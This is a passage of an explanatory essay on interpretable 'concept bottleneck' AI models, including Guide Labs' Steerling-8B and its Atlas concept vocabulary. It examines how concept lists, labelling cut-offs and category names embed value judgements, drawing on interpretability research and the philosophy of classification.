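# Who chooses the ontology when AI models are built to think in human concepts

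## What does it mean to build a model that works in human concepts?

A legible-by-design model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose builders set out, before training it, to make its internal steps readable by people. Most AI models are neural networks that turn their input into long lists of numbers and transform those lists repeatedly to produce an output. Nobody has given the numbers in between a meaning, so anyone who wants to know why the network produced a particular output, such as a loan refusal, has to investigate it after training. A legible-by-design model computes its predictions using quantities that its builders named from the start, such as "bone spur" or "stable income". These names form the model's concept vocabulary, which lets people read and correct the model within the limits of what the vocabulary contains.

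### Scores for concepts, then a prediction

The best-known design of this kind is the concept bottleneck model. Researchers were already recognising faces and animals by way of named attributes in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon beat those early systems on accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea for modern networks and gave it its present name. The model works in two steps:

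c = φ(x)

y = ψ(c)

Here x is the input, say an x-ray image. The function φ is a neural network that turns the image into a list of scores c, one for each concept. The function ψ, usually much smaller, turns those scores into the prediction y. The scores are a bottleneck because ψ never receives the image itself and so cannot use any information the scores leave out.

To train such a model, developers need examples that come with the right concept values as well as the right answer. Each step has its own loss, a number that measures error and that training pushes down. The concept loss compares φ(x) with the concept labels, and the prediction loss compares ψ(φ(x)) with the correct answer. Developers can train the two steps separately, or together by minimising

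prediction loss + λ × concept loss,

where the weight λ sets how much it matters that the scores live up to their names.

Koh and colleagues built one model to grade the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays using ten concepts that radiologists use, and another to identify 200 bird species in photographs using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. On the knees, the jointly trained version did slightly better than an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3. On the birds it did somewhat worse, getting 19.9% of species wrong against 17.5%. Working through named concepts therefore had little effect on accuracy, but it required concept labels. The bird labels were noisy, so the team decided each attribute by majority within a species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled black-winged, including any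 that were pale.

Unlike an ordinary network, this kind of model lets a person change a concept's value. A radiologist who sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can set that score to "absent", and ψ recomputes the grade. Researchers call this an intervention. Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by copying in concept values from the dataset. Correcting just two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error substantially, from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But they wanted more careful studies with people before concluding that a radiologist and a model together would do better than either alone. An intervention also changes only the value inside the model. Swelling may help predict arthritis without causing it, so editing the "swelling" score doesn't show what would happen if a doctor reduced the swelling.

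Interventions work only to the extent that the scores measure the concepts they are named after. When the team set λ very low for the knee model, so that training put most of the weight on the final grade, replacing the model's scores with the true concept values made its predictions slightly worse. The scores had come to encode something other than the named concepts, a problem known as leakage.

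### A loan decided on three concepts

An invented example shows how much a model's decisions depend on the list of concepts. A bank's model marks each of three concepts as present (1) or absent (0) for each applicant, and ψ is a weighted sum: stable income adds 2 points, heavy debt subtracts 1.5, and long residence at one address adds 1. The bank approves a loan at 1.5 points or more.

| Applicant | Stable income (+2) | Heavy debt (−1.5) | Long residence (+1) | Total | Decision |
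|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as first scored | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Refused |
| A, after a clerk's correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Approved |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Refused |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Approved |

Applicant A has only long residence marked as present, so the total is too low for a loan. A clerk looks at the file, sees that the model misread the payslips, and sets "stable income" to present. The total rises to 3 and the loan is approved. The clerk doesn't need to retrain the model or understand a neural network. An outsider can also see from the table that B and C differ only in how long they have lived at their address, and ask whether a bank should lend on that basis. Guide Labs, a company that develops legible-by-design models, wants to serve users like these, including a loan officer checking whether a model relies unfairly on gender or race.

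Suppose another applicant has no steady wage but has repaid three earlier loans on time. The clerk can read every number and see that the refusal is a mistake, but there is no score to correct, because the model has no concept for repayment history. The only way to get the loan approved is to falsify one of the three existing scores. Or suppose a fruit picker earns the same amount every year, all of it between June and October. Whether that income counts as "stable" depends on where somebody drew the line when labelling the training examples, and the only options are yes and no. Training can adjust the weights on the three concepts, but it will not add a fourth or split one in two.

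Koh and colleagues pasted the birds in their photos onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared against one kind of scenery in training and another in testing. The ordinary network had learned to rely on the scenery and got 62.7% of the birds wrong, while the jointly trained concept model got 48.2% wrong. They cautioned that this benefit also depended on which concepts they had used, and that they would not expect it from an arbitrary set.

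### From ten concepts to the whole of written language

Ten concepts can capture much of what is needed to grade a knee, but they can't cover the recipes, statutes, love letters and computer code that a language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting words or pieces of words, has to handle. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), describes the usual problem that a strict bottleneck discards information the task needs but the concept list lacks. Many designers therefore add a side channel, a path for whatever the named concepts miss. Koh and colleagues had already noted that if information about a concept can also travel through the side channel, changing that concept's score no longer changes everything the model does with the concept.

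Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, brings this compromise to a language model with eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. For each position in a text, an ordinary language model computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, and passes it to an output layer that gives every possible next piece of text a score. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe a "concept module" that they place between the two. In the finished model, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set it out, the module rewrites the internal state as a sum:

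internal state = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual

Known concepts are those that Guide Labs named before training and taught to the model with labelled text. Guide Labs compiled the list of these concepts largely with the help of other language models. Discovered concepts are those that the model forms during training and that people name afterwards, if at all. Madsen and colleagues call them "unknown". The residual is whatever remains. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports about 33,000 known and 100,000 discovered concepts.

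Each concept has a strength between 0 and 1 at each position, and a fixed direction, which is a list of numbers that the model learns. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so a concept's contribution to a word's score is its strength times the match between its direction and that word. If a concept for court procedure has strength 0.9 and its direction matches the word "judge" at 2, it adds 1.8 points to the score of "judge". A user can list all such contributions in order of size. Later in training, the developers limited the model to 32 known and 128 discovered concepts at a time, which keeps the list short enough to read.

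The sum always equals the original state, partly because the residual is defined as that state minus the two concept parts. A model could satisfy the equation even if its concepts contributed almost nothing. Guide Labs therefore trained Steerling-8B to keep the residual small, and Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the size of the contributions to its output scores. That figure pools known and discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much comes from the list that people can read. The discovered concepts learn by capturing what the known ones fail to explain. Guide Labs found that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, but leaving it out of smaller trial runs reduced capability enough that the developers kept it.

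Users can also push the model towards a concept or away from it, which the developers call steering. Having a named concept to steer with doesn't guarantee that steering works smoothly. Madsen and colleagues tried it on 72 randomly chosen concepts, with another language model grading the results from 0 to 2. At the end of the main training run, steering put more of the concept into the text than a written request did (1.07 against 0.91), but the writing was worse (0.97 for quality against 1.59). About a third of the concepts, among the rarer ones, never became active however hard the researchers pushed. Further training, which included practice at responding to steering, raised the steered scores to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality.

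Madsen and colleagues report that the base model averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged 48.2% to 67.3%. The instruction-following version averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, where five comparable models ranged from 27.9% to 55.4%. The system is small and experimental. When Plant and Guo (2026) announced a public platform for it in *Introducing Clarity*, they offered access by invitation, as a research preview. Its makers do not claim that people can understand all of it. The layers that compute the internal state are still an ordinary neural network, and people can inspect only the last stretch, from concepts to words.

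### Names before training or names afterwards

Most researchers who study the insides of language models try to explain a model that has already been trained. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the internal states of the first. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each internal state by adding up a few of them. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the passages where it is active. In one well-known case, they named a feature after the Golden Gate Bridge because it responded to mentions of the bridge.

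In *From Found to Designed*, Shani (2026) argues that people should design the concepts in language models instead of finding them, as they mostly do now. One of her reasons is that found concepts are unstable, since only a fraction of the features come back when researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder from a different random starting point. Gao and colleagues add that the state an autoencoder rebuilds from its features only approximates the model's real one, so an explanation in terms of features describes something slightly different from what the model computed. Koh and colleagues tried to read their bird attributes out of an ordinary network after training and got 9% of them wrong, against 3% in the concept bottleneck model.

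Researchers who study finished models have not settled how far their methods can go. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) warns against assuming that a direction in a model's internal states stands for a concept. It reports that adding a single direction at four different strengths steered a language model towards four different tasks. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) is more hopeful, and argues that even single neurons have roles that people can describe concisely. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training a model to put internal states into sentences instead of using a fixed dictionary. This method helped the company Anthropic audit one of its models before release.

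Somebody chooses the words in all of these methods too. A bad name for a feature misleads the reader but doesn't change the model, and another researcher can propose a better one. In a legible-by-design model, people choose the names first and training shapes the model around them, so a bad choice becomes part of how the model works.

### Ontologies and their authors

The word for such choices is ontology, which has two meanings. In philosophy, it is the study of what exists and what kinds of things there are, including whether numbers are things and whether a nation is anything more than its people. Engineers borrowed the word for an explicit description of the kinds of things a system represents and how they relate. A bank's ontology might specify that every loan has at least one borrower and that a borrower belongs to a household. A taxonomy is a set of categories arranged in a hierarchy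 from general to specific, such as debt, then secured debt, then mortgage. The loan model's three concepts are barely an ontology, since the list does not relate them, but they already determine which facts about an applicant can affect its output.

Philosophers who disagree about what exists usually suppose that at most one of them is right, but engineers can use several ontologies at once. A bank and a tax office may have good reasons to count different things as income, and this does no harm as long as everyone remembers which ontology is in use. That is harder to remember once a model has learned to work in one ontology and applies it to everyone it assesses.

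For the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues could use concepts that radiologists had already agreed on, having graded arthritis by bone spurs and joint space since the 1950s. They thought medicine was a promising field for their method partly because such concepts already existed. In the loan example, the bank or a firm that sells software to banks would write the list, and the applicants would have no part in it. Shani observes that developers take concepts either from human sources or from the model's own learning, and that they mostly make this choice without stating it. In her view, concepts that people impose are easier to read, but if developers fix them too early, the model may merge things that it would otherwise have learned to tell apart. No profession has a finished list for a model that is meant to handle any text at all. Somebody has to write one, and it is not obvious who that should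 be or what would give them the authority.

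## Where do such models get their concepts?

Developers can take a concept vocabulary from people who know the subject, ask a language model to write one, or extract one from a large body of text. The makers of Steerling-8B extracted theirs and had language models do nearly all of the writing.

### Attributes from a birdwatching tool

The bird attributes in Koh and colleagues' model come from the CUB dataset, which Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They took 312 yes-or-no attributes from an online tool for identifying birds, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to mark them on nearly 12,000 photographs. The tool's designers had therefore chosen the attributes, and they chose them to help people identify species. The workers decided only which attributes applied to each bird, such as whether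 its breast was "buff" or "rufous".

Koh and colleagues settled each attribute by majority within a species, then dropped any that fewer than ten species had, which cut the list from 312 to 112. An attribute with few examples is hard for a model to learn, but a marking that only three species share may be what a birdwatcher needs to tell those species from the rest.

The majority vote can also cause a correction to make the model's prediction worse. If most photographs of northern cardinals show the red males, the mostly brown females are labelled red too. Correcting the colour score to match a photograph of a female then moves it away from the value that the model learned to associate with cardinals.

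Readers can at least find out who made each of these choices, and a list of 112 attributes is short enough to read and argue with. But somebody has to mark every concept on every example, and researchers turned to language models largely to avoid that work.

### Concepts that a language model lists

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) got their concepts from GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, instead of from the birdwatching tool and the workers. For each class their model had to recognise, they asked GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising it, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Software then removed long phrases, near-duplicates and anything too close to the name of the class. Another model, trained to match images with text, scored each photograph on each concept. The researchers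 still decided what to ask GPT-3 and how strictly to filter its answers.

Models built on such lists can be accurate, but that is weak evidence that the concepts are good. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that large sets of attributes from a language model performed almost the same as random words. Given enough attribute scores, a classifier can find a useful pattern in them whatever the attributes are called. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) compared several models of this kind with expert annotations and found that the machine-made labels differed appreciably from the experts' on some tasks. Models that predicted their concepts accurately did not reliably do well on other measures of concept quality.

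Madsen and colleagues reviewed the existing lists of concepts for text before making their own. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to define concepts for sorting reviews and news stories. These worked for those tasks but were far too narrow for general text. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024) had a dictionary of 40,000 entries. They chose the entries by counting words in the Brown Corpus, a collection of American prose printed in 1961, and used GPT-4 only to write sentences illustrating each word. Madsen and colleagues objected that single words cannot capture a topic that takes several sentences to express.

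They wanted a list of concepts that covered both broad themes and fine details, applied to short passages, included tone as well as subject matter, and reflected the range of text that language models learn from. They also wanted concepts that relevant experts "can understand and would want to use when assessing a language model's behavior".

### Atlas, a vocabulary extracted from text

Guide Labs calls its pipeline Atlas. Monson, Azim and Adebayo (2025) first described it in *Atlas*, and Madsen and colleagues later gave a fuller account. At every step, the developers made some decisions themselves and left others to a model.

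| Step | Result | Chosen by the developers | Left to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather documents | 6.6 million documents | Sources, and a balance between kinds of text | An earlier quality filter on the web pages |
| Cut them into passages | 44 million passages | Length of a passage | Finding where sentences end |
| Tag the passages | About 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct | The form to fill in | Every tag |
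| Group the tags | 80,000 clusters | Number of clusters | Which tags are similar |
| Remove incoherent clusters | 62,557 clusters | Pass marks | Coherence scores |
| Name and merge the rest | About 33,606 concepts | How similar is too similar | Names and descriptions |
| Add special lists | About 126 more labels | The labels | Which passages they fit |
| Label the training text | 11 billion labelled passages | Cut-offs and maximum numbers | Every label |

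The developers balanced their sample among general web pages, academic and encyclopedic writing, mathematics, computer code, and questions with answers. Madsen and colleagues list these five categories, while Monson and colleagues list six, with about a million documents each. The web pages came from DCLM, a dataset whose makers had used a model to select pages resembling the example questions and answers used to train chatbots.

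Each passage was about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary prose, or 256 of mathematics or code. Madsen and colleagues chose short passages because a model that tags a whole document tends to produce a vague summary. Short passages suit concepts that show up within a paragraph, but an argument developed over ten pages, or a narrator revealed as unreliable in the last chapter, is hard to tag from a hundred words.

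Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open model from the French company Mistral, then filled in a form for each passage. The form for web text had fields for the main topic, purpose, tone and minor topics. The form for mathematics included fields for the method and the type of passage, such as a lemma or a worked example. For a web passage retelling a Pokémon episode in which the characters go fishing, the main tags included "anime" and "adventure", the purpose was "storytelling", the tone was "lighthearted", and the minor tags included "lure-use" and "strategy-mistakes". No field for web text was set aside for whose point of view the passage takes, so a concept of that kind could enter the list only under another heading.

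The developers picked Mistral mainly for its reliability. Phi models kept falling into repetitive loops, and Qwen2.5-7B gave better tags but often returned the wrong number of fields. With 44 million passages, even a 1% formatting error rate would have spoiled nearly half a million answers. Mistral was the smallest model that consistently followed the required format. These are sensible engineering reasons, but they have little to do with whether Mistral's tags match what anyone else would say the passages are about.

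At this stage the developers wanted as many tags as possible because, as Madsen and colleagues point out, later steps can merge synonyms but cannot recover a concept that was never tagged. To check the tags, they had a language model rate how well each one fitted its passage from 1 to 5. The average over 21.3 million ratings was 3.62, and 97.5% of the ratings were at least 2, which the team counted as a success. This was an easy threshold to meet, since the instructions defined 2 as a tangential connection or a surface-level mention. The model that rated the tags, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, had also generated them. Three people rated the tags on 50 passages as well, and their ratings were about 0.4 points higher than the model's, which suggests that the model was not too lenient. Neither check could detect missing tags.

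#### From tags to names

To group the tags, the developers used a model that turns each one into a list of 768 numbers, so that tags with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard procedure called k-means then sorted the tags into clusters around central points, putting "missing pet" with "missing dog", for example. The user of k-means has to set the number of clusters in advance. Nobody knows how many concepts there are in written English, so the developers tried nine values from 100 to 100,000 and had Mistral rate how well the tags in each cluster belonged together. They settled on 80,000 because the ratings levelled off towards that number, and further splitting would have taken more resources for little gain.

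They then removed 17,443 clusters, more than a fifth of the total, because Mistral had rated them too low. To be kept, a cluster needed at least 9 out of 10 for the tags at its centre, 8 for a random selection and 7 for the tags at its edge. Many of the rejected clusters were probably noise, such as tags that shared a word but not a meaning. But the test can't distinguish a cluster that makes no sense from one that makes sense only to people whose usage Mistral models poorly.

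For each remaining cluster, Mistral received 50 to 100 of its tags, with common tags more likely to be included, and wrote a name of one to six words and a one-sentence description. Many of these names overlapped, so the developers linked concepts whose names and descriptions were very similar, had software find groups of closely linked concepts, and used a language model to write a single name for each group. They repeated this with a looser standard of similarity each time, until few concepts were left to merge. Since the software looks for groups, two concepts can be merged because both resemble a third. The merging removed a little under half of the named clusters. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that some overlap remains, since knowledge does not divide cleanly.

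Monson and colleagues stress that the language model named structure already in the tags and did not invent concepts from nothing. That is partly fair, but a language model had written the tags too. The names also matter a good deal to anyone who relies on them later. In the examples they give, a passage about two gods competing to marry the goddess Inanna has the tag "goddess-suitors", which leads to the concept "Divine Feminine Figures". The description of "Gravitational effects" is about energy loss from tidal forces. The tag "icy-satellites" leads to "Planetary moons", whose description covers natural satellites "with icy compositions". Somebody who saw only the name would expect the concept to include the Earth's moon, which is mostly rock.

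#### The lists that the developers wrote

Guide Labs usually puts the number of known concepts at 33,732. About 33,606 came from the clusters. The others are roughly 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for matters relevant to alignment (whether an AI system behaves as people intend). Madsen and colleagues say they defined these lists themselves and then had a language model decide which labels fitted each passage.

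These labels make up fewer than 4 in every 1,000, but they include those that describe groups of people and those that flag behaviour relevant to AI safety. Because 38 labels have to cover every demographic reference in the training text, it matters which groups have their own label and which share one. Madsen and colleagues give the size of each list but not its entries. Guide Labs doesn't list them on the front page of the model's public code repository, *Steerling*, either, but promises a later guide to finding a particular concept's number. Monson and colleagues put a map of the vocabulary online, but it shows only a tenth of the concepts. Someone who takes apart the released files may be able to find more, but a loan applicant or journalist who reads the documentation cannot tell which groups the 38 labels name.

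#### What counts as an example

A model with a list of concept names still has to learn when each concept applies. Steerling-8B learned this from labelled text. There was far too much text for people to label, so the developers trained a smaller model, the annotator, to do it. They trained the annotator on about 2.3 million passages that carried concepts from the earlier steps, selected so that rare concepts had enough examples. A concept counted as present in a passage if any of the passage's tags had led to it. Nobody had checked whether the other concepts were absent, so the developers used a training method that treats missing labels as unknown.

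The annotator then labelled some 11 billion passages, with a cut-off score and a maximum number of labels for each kind of concept. In practice, the concept "Interpersonal disputes" means whatever the annotator marks as one. Monson and colleagues at first reported that the annotator's labels scored mostly between 3.5 and 4.3 out of 5, but they measured this on passages used to train it. On 597,000 passages held back for testing, Madsen and colleagues found an average of 2.94, just under the mark for "moderately present". The labels that gave Steerling-8B's concepts their meaning are therefore usually relevant, but looser than the tags used to build the concept list.

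### How science came to be 38% of the list

Once they had the vocabulary, the developers checked what it covered by sorting the concepts according to the Library of Congress Classification, the scheme the United States' national library uses to arrange its books. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, technology and the social sciences for 15% each, and medicine for 8%. The other sixteen main branches, including law, religion, history, literature and the arts, make up the remaining 24%. Madsen and colleagues say this distribution reflects the text the model was trained on "rather than an editorial choice about which domains matter".

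Nobody set a quota for science, but Madsen and colleagues did choose the documents, and they gave mathematics, code and academic writing each about as much space as the general web. This choice affected the tags. Monson and colleagues' list of the most frequent ones begins with "academic writing", "research reporting", "science research", "biology" and "physics". A developer who gave the same space to novels, sermons, court records and letters to newspapers would almost certainly have ended up with a different list. Madsen and colleagues explain that they chose the mixture as material for finding concepts and wanted it to span many styles and fields, which is a reasonable editorial aim.

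The sample also differs from Steerling-8B's training text. Guide Labs says it trained the model on an augmented version of Nemotron-CC-HQ, a filtered collection of web pages. General web pages made up only a fifth or a sixth of the balanced sample and came from a different collection, so the percentages describe the sample better than they describe the training text.

The share of concepts classed as science depends partly on how many different expressions a field has and partly on how the Library of Congress classifies subjects, so even for the sample, it doesn't measure how much of the text is about science. Each distinct tag went into the clustering once, regardless of how many passages had it. Grief may come up in more documents than polymer chemistry, but it fills only a few clusters if Mistral always used the same few tags for it, while polymer chemistry's thousands of technical terms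 can fill many. The Library of Congress also files mathematics under science, and analysis, geometry and algebra alone supply more than 3,700 concepts, about 11% of the list.

Madsen and colleagues used the library's scheme to describe the concepts they had and to draw a varied selection of them for testing. They could also have used it to look for concepts the sample left out. The concepts fall under only about 2,600 of the 6,517 headings in the scheme's outline, and the other 3,900 or so would be an obvious place to look. An empty heading need not mean that a concept is missing, though, because the concept may sit one level higher or lower.

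Guide Labs has since used an improved pipeline to build a second vocabulary from different text, about 15 million web documents (Monson, 2026, *The FineWeb Concept Atlas*). This vocabulary has 16,790 concepts, half as many as the first, ranging from NASCAR racing and hepatitis C to the city of Fort Wayne, Indiana. Because the pipeline and the text both changed, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the text.

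The kinds of concept also changed. The first vocabulary covered content, tone, demographic references and alignment, while the second covers content, tone, type of document and named entities, such as a particular place or company. An average passage gets 6.9 labels for tone and 5.7 for content, and the label "matter-of-fact" applies to 83.58% of all passages. Monson attributes the pairing of "matter-of-fact" with "Informational", which covers three quarters of the passages, to the educational tone of the collection. A label this common does little to distinguish passages, but somebody still had to decide to give tone its own category and drop the one for demographic references. Guide Labs released this second dataset in full, so outsiders can look up every concept and the passages labelled with it.

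### Whether people recognise the names

A language model can give a confident name to a meaningless collection of words, and a language model acting as judge may well approve of it. Madsen and colleagues recognised this danger and tested for it with people. For each concept they made a list of "lifted" words, which are unusually common in the passages carrying that concept. They ranked each word w for a concept c by

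lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w),

the frequency of the word in the concept's passages divided by its frequency in all passages. If "verdict" makes up 1 in 500 words in passages about criminal trials and 1 in 50,000 words overall, its lift is 100. The team left out very rare words, which can reach a high lift by accident.

They then picked 100 concepts, ten from each of the nine largest branches of the library scheme and ten from the rest. Nine people saw only the lifted words, named each set they were given, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. The average rating was 3.52. The raters found a recognisable concept in 55% of their 303 responses, were unsure in 27%, and saw noise or incoherence in 17%.

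In the second part, eight people rated how well several names fitted the same words, without knowing where the names came from. They covered 34 concepts and, for each one, saw the name from Atlas, usually two names that people had written in the first part, and two wrong names from related concepts. Nobody rated a name they had written. Atlas names averaged 3.98 and human names 3.50. Wrong names averaged 2.72 when they came from a concept with a similar-sounding name and 2.08 when they came from a nearby place in the library scheme, so the raters were not just approving anything plausible. In direct comparisons, the Atlas name had a 62% chance of beating a human one.

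This is good evidence that the names are recognisable, but weaker evidence that a language model names concepts better than people do, because the people who wrote names saw only a list of words, sometimes from technical fields they may not have known, while Mistral was given dozens of descriptive tags. Madsen and colleagues also say that the study supports their way of naming concepts but doesn't certify each name. They recommend further checks for particular subjects or concepts before anyone relies on them.

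The nine annotators saw only the concepts that remained after the documents were chosen and the concepts were tagged, filtered and merged. They could not notice that a concept was missing if Mistral never tagged it or the filter removed it. The team did not ask whether two merged concepts should have stayed separate, or whether a name would suit the people it describes. The team also gives no background for the annotators, so it is unclear who would recognise the names. The goal was to find concepts that people would want to use when assessing a model, but the team did not ask the annotators whether they would want to use these.

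## How can a list of categories carry a value judgement?

A concept such as "bone spur" or "heavy debt" doesn't praise or blame anyone, but a developer who puts it on a list may be doing more than recording what is there. The best-known argument for this comes from two sociologists of technology, Bowker and Star (1999). *Sorting Things Out* describes a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to do some kind of work. Ideally, the boxes would follow one consistent principle, never overlap, and cover everything. Bowker and Star had never seen a working system that met these conditions, and they doubted that one could exist. For example, librarians put bestsellers on a separate shelf and lock up rare books, whatever their catalogue numbers, and a property developer may have financial reasons for not recording a new species on a building site.

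No classification system can cover everything consistently, so its makers have to decide what to give up. Bowker and Star conclude that "each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another". They call this inescapable and not bad in itself, but it is still an ethical choice, because the makers could have favoured a different point of view and people gain or lose by the result. A school that sorts its pupils by standardised tests rewards some skills and overlooks others. United States immigration officials classified some races and classes as more desirable than others, which led to quotas favouring affluent people from northern and western Europe.

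This doesn't mean that every such choice matters much. Bowker and Star admit that the victory of VHS videotapes over Betamax may seem ethically neutral, although they think that even collective choices of this kind have moral weight. Concept vocabularies are still worth examining because somebody could have written a different list, and the change would have helped some people more than others. How much it would have mattered depends on the decisions behind each label.

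### Five decisions behind two labels

In Guide Labs' example of its labelled text, the sentence "Alice likes ice cream" has the labels "Female" and "Dessert". Each label depends on several decisions, even though both seem obvious.

Somebody had to decide which concepts to include. The sentence is about liking something, yet neither label mentions liking. A market researcher might have wanted "Preference", and a nutritionist "Dairy". "Female" is useful to a loan officer who wants to check whether a model relies on gender, because people can only look up a concept by name if it has one. Including the label also trains the model to register Alice's gender in a sentence where gender makes no difference. Some people would rather the model did not sort them by gender, but if the concept were left out, the model could still learn to use gender through its discovered concepts, where it would be harder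 to find.

Whoever applies the labels also has to decide where each concept's boundary lies and how much evidence is enough. The sentence doesn't state Alice's gender, so labelling Alice as female relies on a first name that the singer Alice Cooper, a man, also has. Ice cream is a dessert after dinner, but it is more of a snack on a beach in the afternoon.

The makers of a list also choose how finely to divide things. "Female" covers both a girl of six and a woman of sixty, whom a doctor would want to put in separate categories. In Atlas, how finely the content concepts were divided depended partly on how similar two concepts had to be to be merged. Madsen and colleagues set this threshold at 0.95 out of 1 for the first round, 0.90 for the second and 0.85 for the third. If they had stopped after the first round, the list would have had about 39,000 concepts instead of about 33,600, and some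 ideas that now share a name would have kept separate names.

The choice of name probably affected "Dessert" and "Female" differently. Madsen and colleagues define a concept as something the model computes with, paired with a card for people to read that has a short name, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words. "Dessert" looks like a content concept, and software grouped the tags for those before a language model named them. Changing the name on the finished card to "Treat" or "Junk food" would alter what readers think of the concept but not what the model computes. "Female" looks like one of the demographic labels that the developers wrote, and a language model used the names of those labels to match them to passages. If the label had been "Woman", the language model might not have applied it to some passages about girls, and Steerling-8B would then have learned a slightly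 different concept.

Developers may also place a concept under a broader heading. Madsen and colleagues arranged their concepts by the Library of Congress Classification, which puts cookery under technology and has a subclass called "The Family. Marriage. Women", whose title does not mention men. This arrangement does not affect Steerling-8B's predictions, so a user who dislikes it can ignore it. The division into content, tone, demographic references and alignment had more effect, because the annotator had a separate cut-off and limit for each group. Moving a concept to another group could therefore change how often it appeared in the labels.

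### How a cut-off weighs one error against another

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s that setting a cut-off score involves a value judgement, though it looks like the most technical of these decisions. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) pointed out that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide how much evidence is enough. That depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis is called inductive risk.

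Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that the problem also comes up earlier, when scientists describe their data. Pathologists examining the same rat liver slides from a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours makes regulators more likely to ban a harmless dose, while counting those slides as healthy makes regulators more likely to permit a harmful one.

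Labelling a sentence involves the same kind of decision on a small scale. Suppose a model estimates a probability p that "Female" fits the sentence about Alice. Let F be the cost of applying the label when it is wrong, and M the cost of leaving it off when it is right. On average, applying the label costs (1 − p) × F and leaving it off costs p × M, so applying it is the better choice when

p > F / (F + M).

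Someone checking a model for gender bias might consider a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a cut-off of 1/5, or 0.2. A company that uses the labels to decide how to address its customers might think the reverse, which gives 0.8. If p is 0.7, the checker applies the label and the company doesn't, even though they agree about the evidence. A developer who sets the cut-off at 0.5 out of habit treats the two errors as equally bad.

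Madsen and colleagues weighed errors in opposite ways at two stages. They first preferred redundant tags to missing ones, but later risked losing good concepts to keep out incoherent ones. Both decisions make sense for building a clean list, but the errors they weighed were flaws in the list. Someone who uses the labels to make decisions about people has other errors to worry about, and may need a different cut-off.

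Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to the people who have to act on it. Steerling-8B partly allows this, because users can choose their own cut-offs for its concept strengths. But it learned those strengths from labels that were either present or absent, so the developers' cut-offs had already affected them.

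### Concepts that describe and judge

Calling ice cream "Junk food" judges it more openly than calling it "Dessert" does. Philosophers call concepts like "Junk food" thick because they describe and evaluate at once. "Bad" is a thin concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that calling an action bad evaluates it without describing it much, whereas an action is selfish only if the person gives themselves some priority over others. Bernard Williams, who introduced the term in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), described thick concepts as both guided by the world and able to guide action. Whether someone acted courageously depends on what they did, and calling the act courageous gives others a reason to admire it.

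A developer might hope to split a thick concept in two, teaching the model the description and leaving the evaluation to its users. Philosophers called separabilists think this is possible in principle. They might analyse "cruel" as "causing suffering with indifference or pleasure, and bad for that reason", and the developer could put only the first half on the list. Opponents such as John McDowell doubt that anyone could work out which actions to group as cruel without understanding why people condemn them. The amount of pain isn't enough to identify cruelty, since a joke can be cruel and a surgeon who hurts a patient may be kind.

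A classifier could learn from examples to recognise cruel acts without disapproving of them, but this would not show that the separabilists are right. The people who labelled the examples would have drawn on their own sense of what is wrong with cruelty, and the classifier could copy their judgements even if no one could have made them from a description alone.

Pekka Väyrynen (2013), in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty*, argues that the evaluation thick words convey comes from how people normally use them in conversation, not from what the words mean. Someone who sees nothing wrong with sexual display won't want to call a show either "lewd" or "not lewd", because both suggest that there is something wrong with being lewd. If disapproval were simply part of the word's meaning, they could reject the disapproval by denying that the show was lewd.

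On this account, a concept named "lewd" could have a purely descriptive meaning. But a language model learns from how people use words. If passages labelled "lewd" often contain disapproving language, the model's direction for the concept may also make that language more likely. A user who turns the concept up would then get disapproval along with the description, whether or not philosophers count disapproval as part of the word's meaning.

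#### Judgements that pass for descriptions

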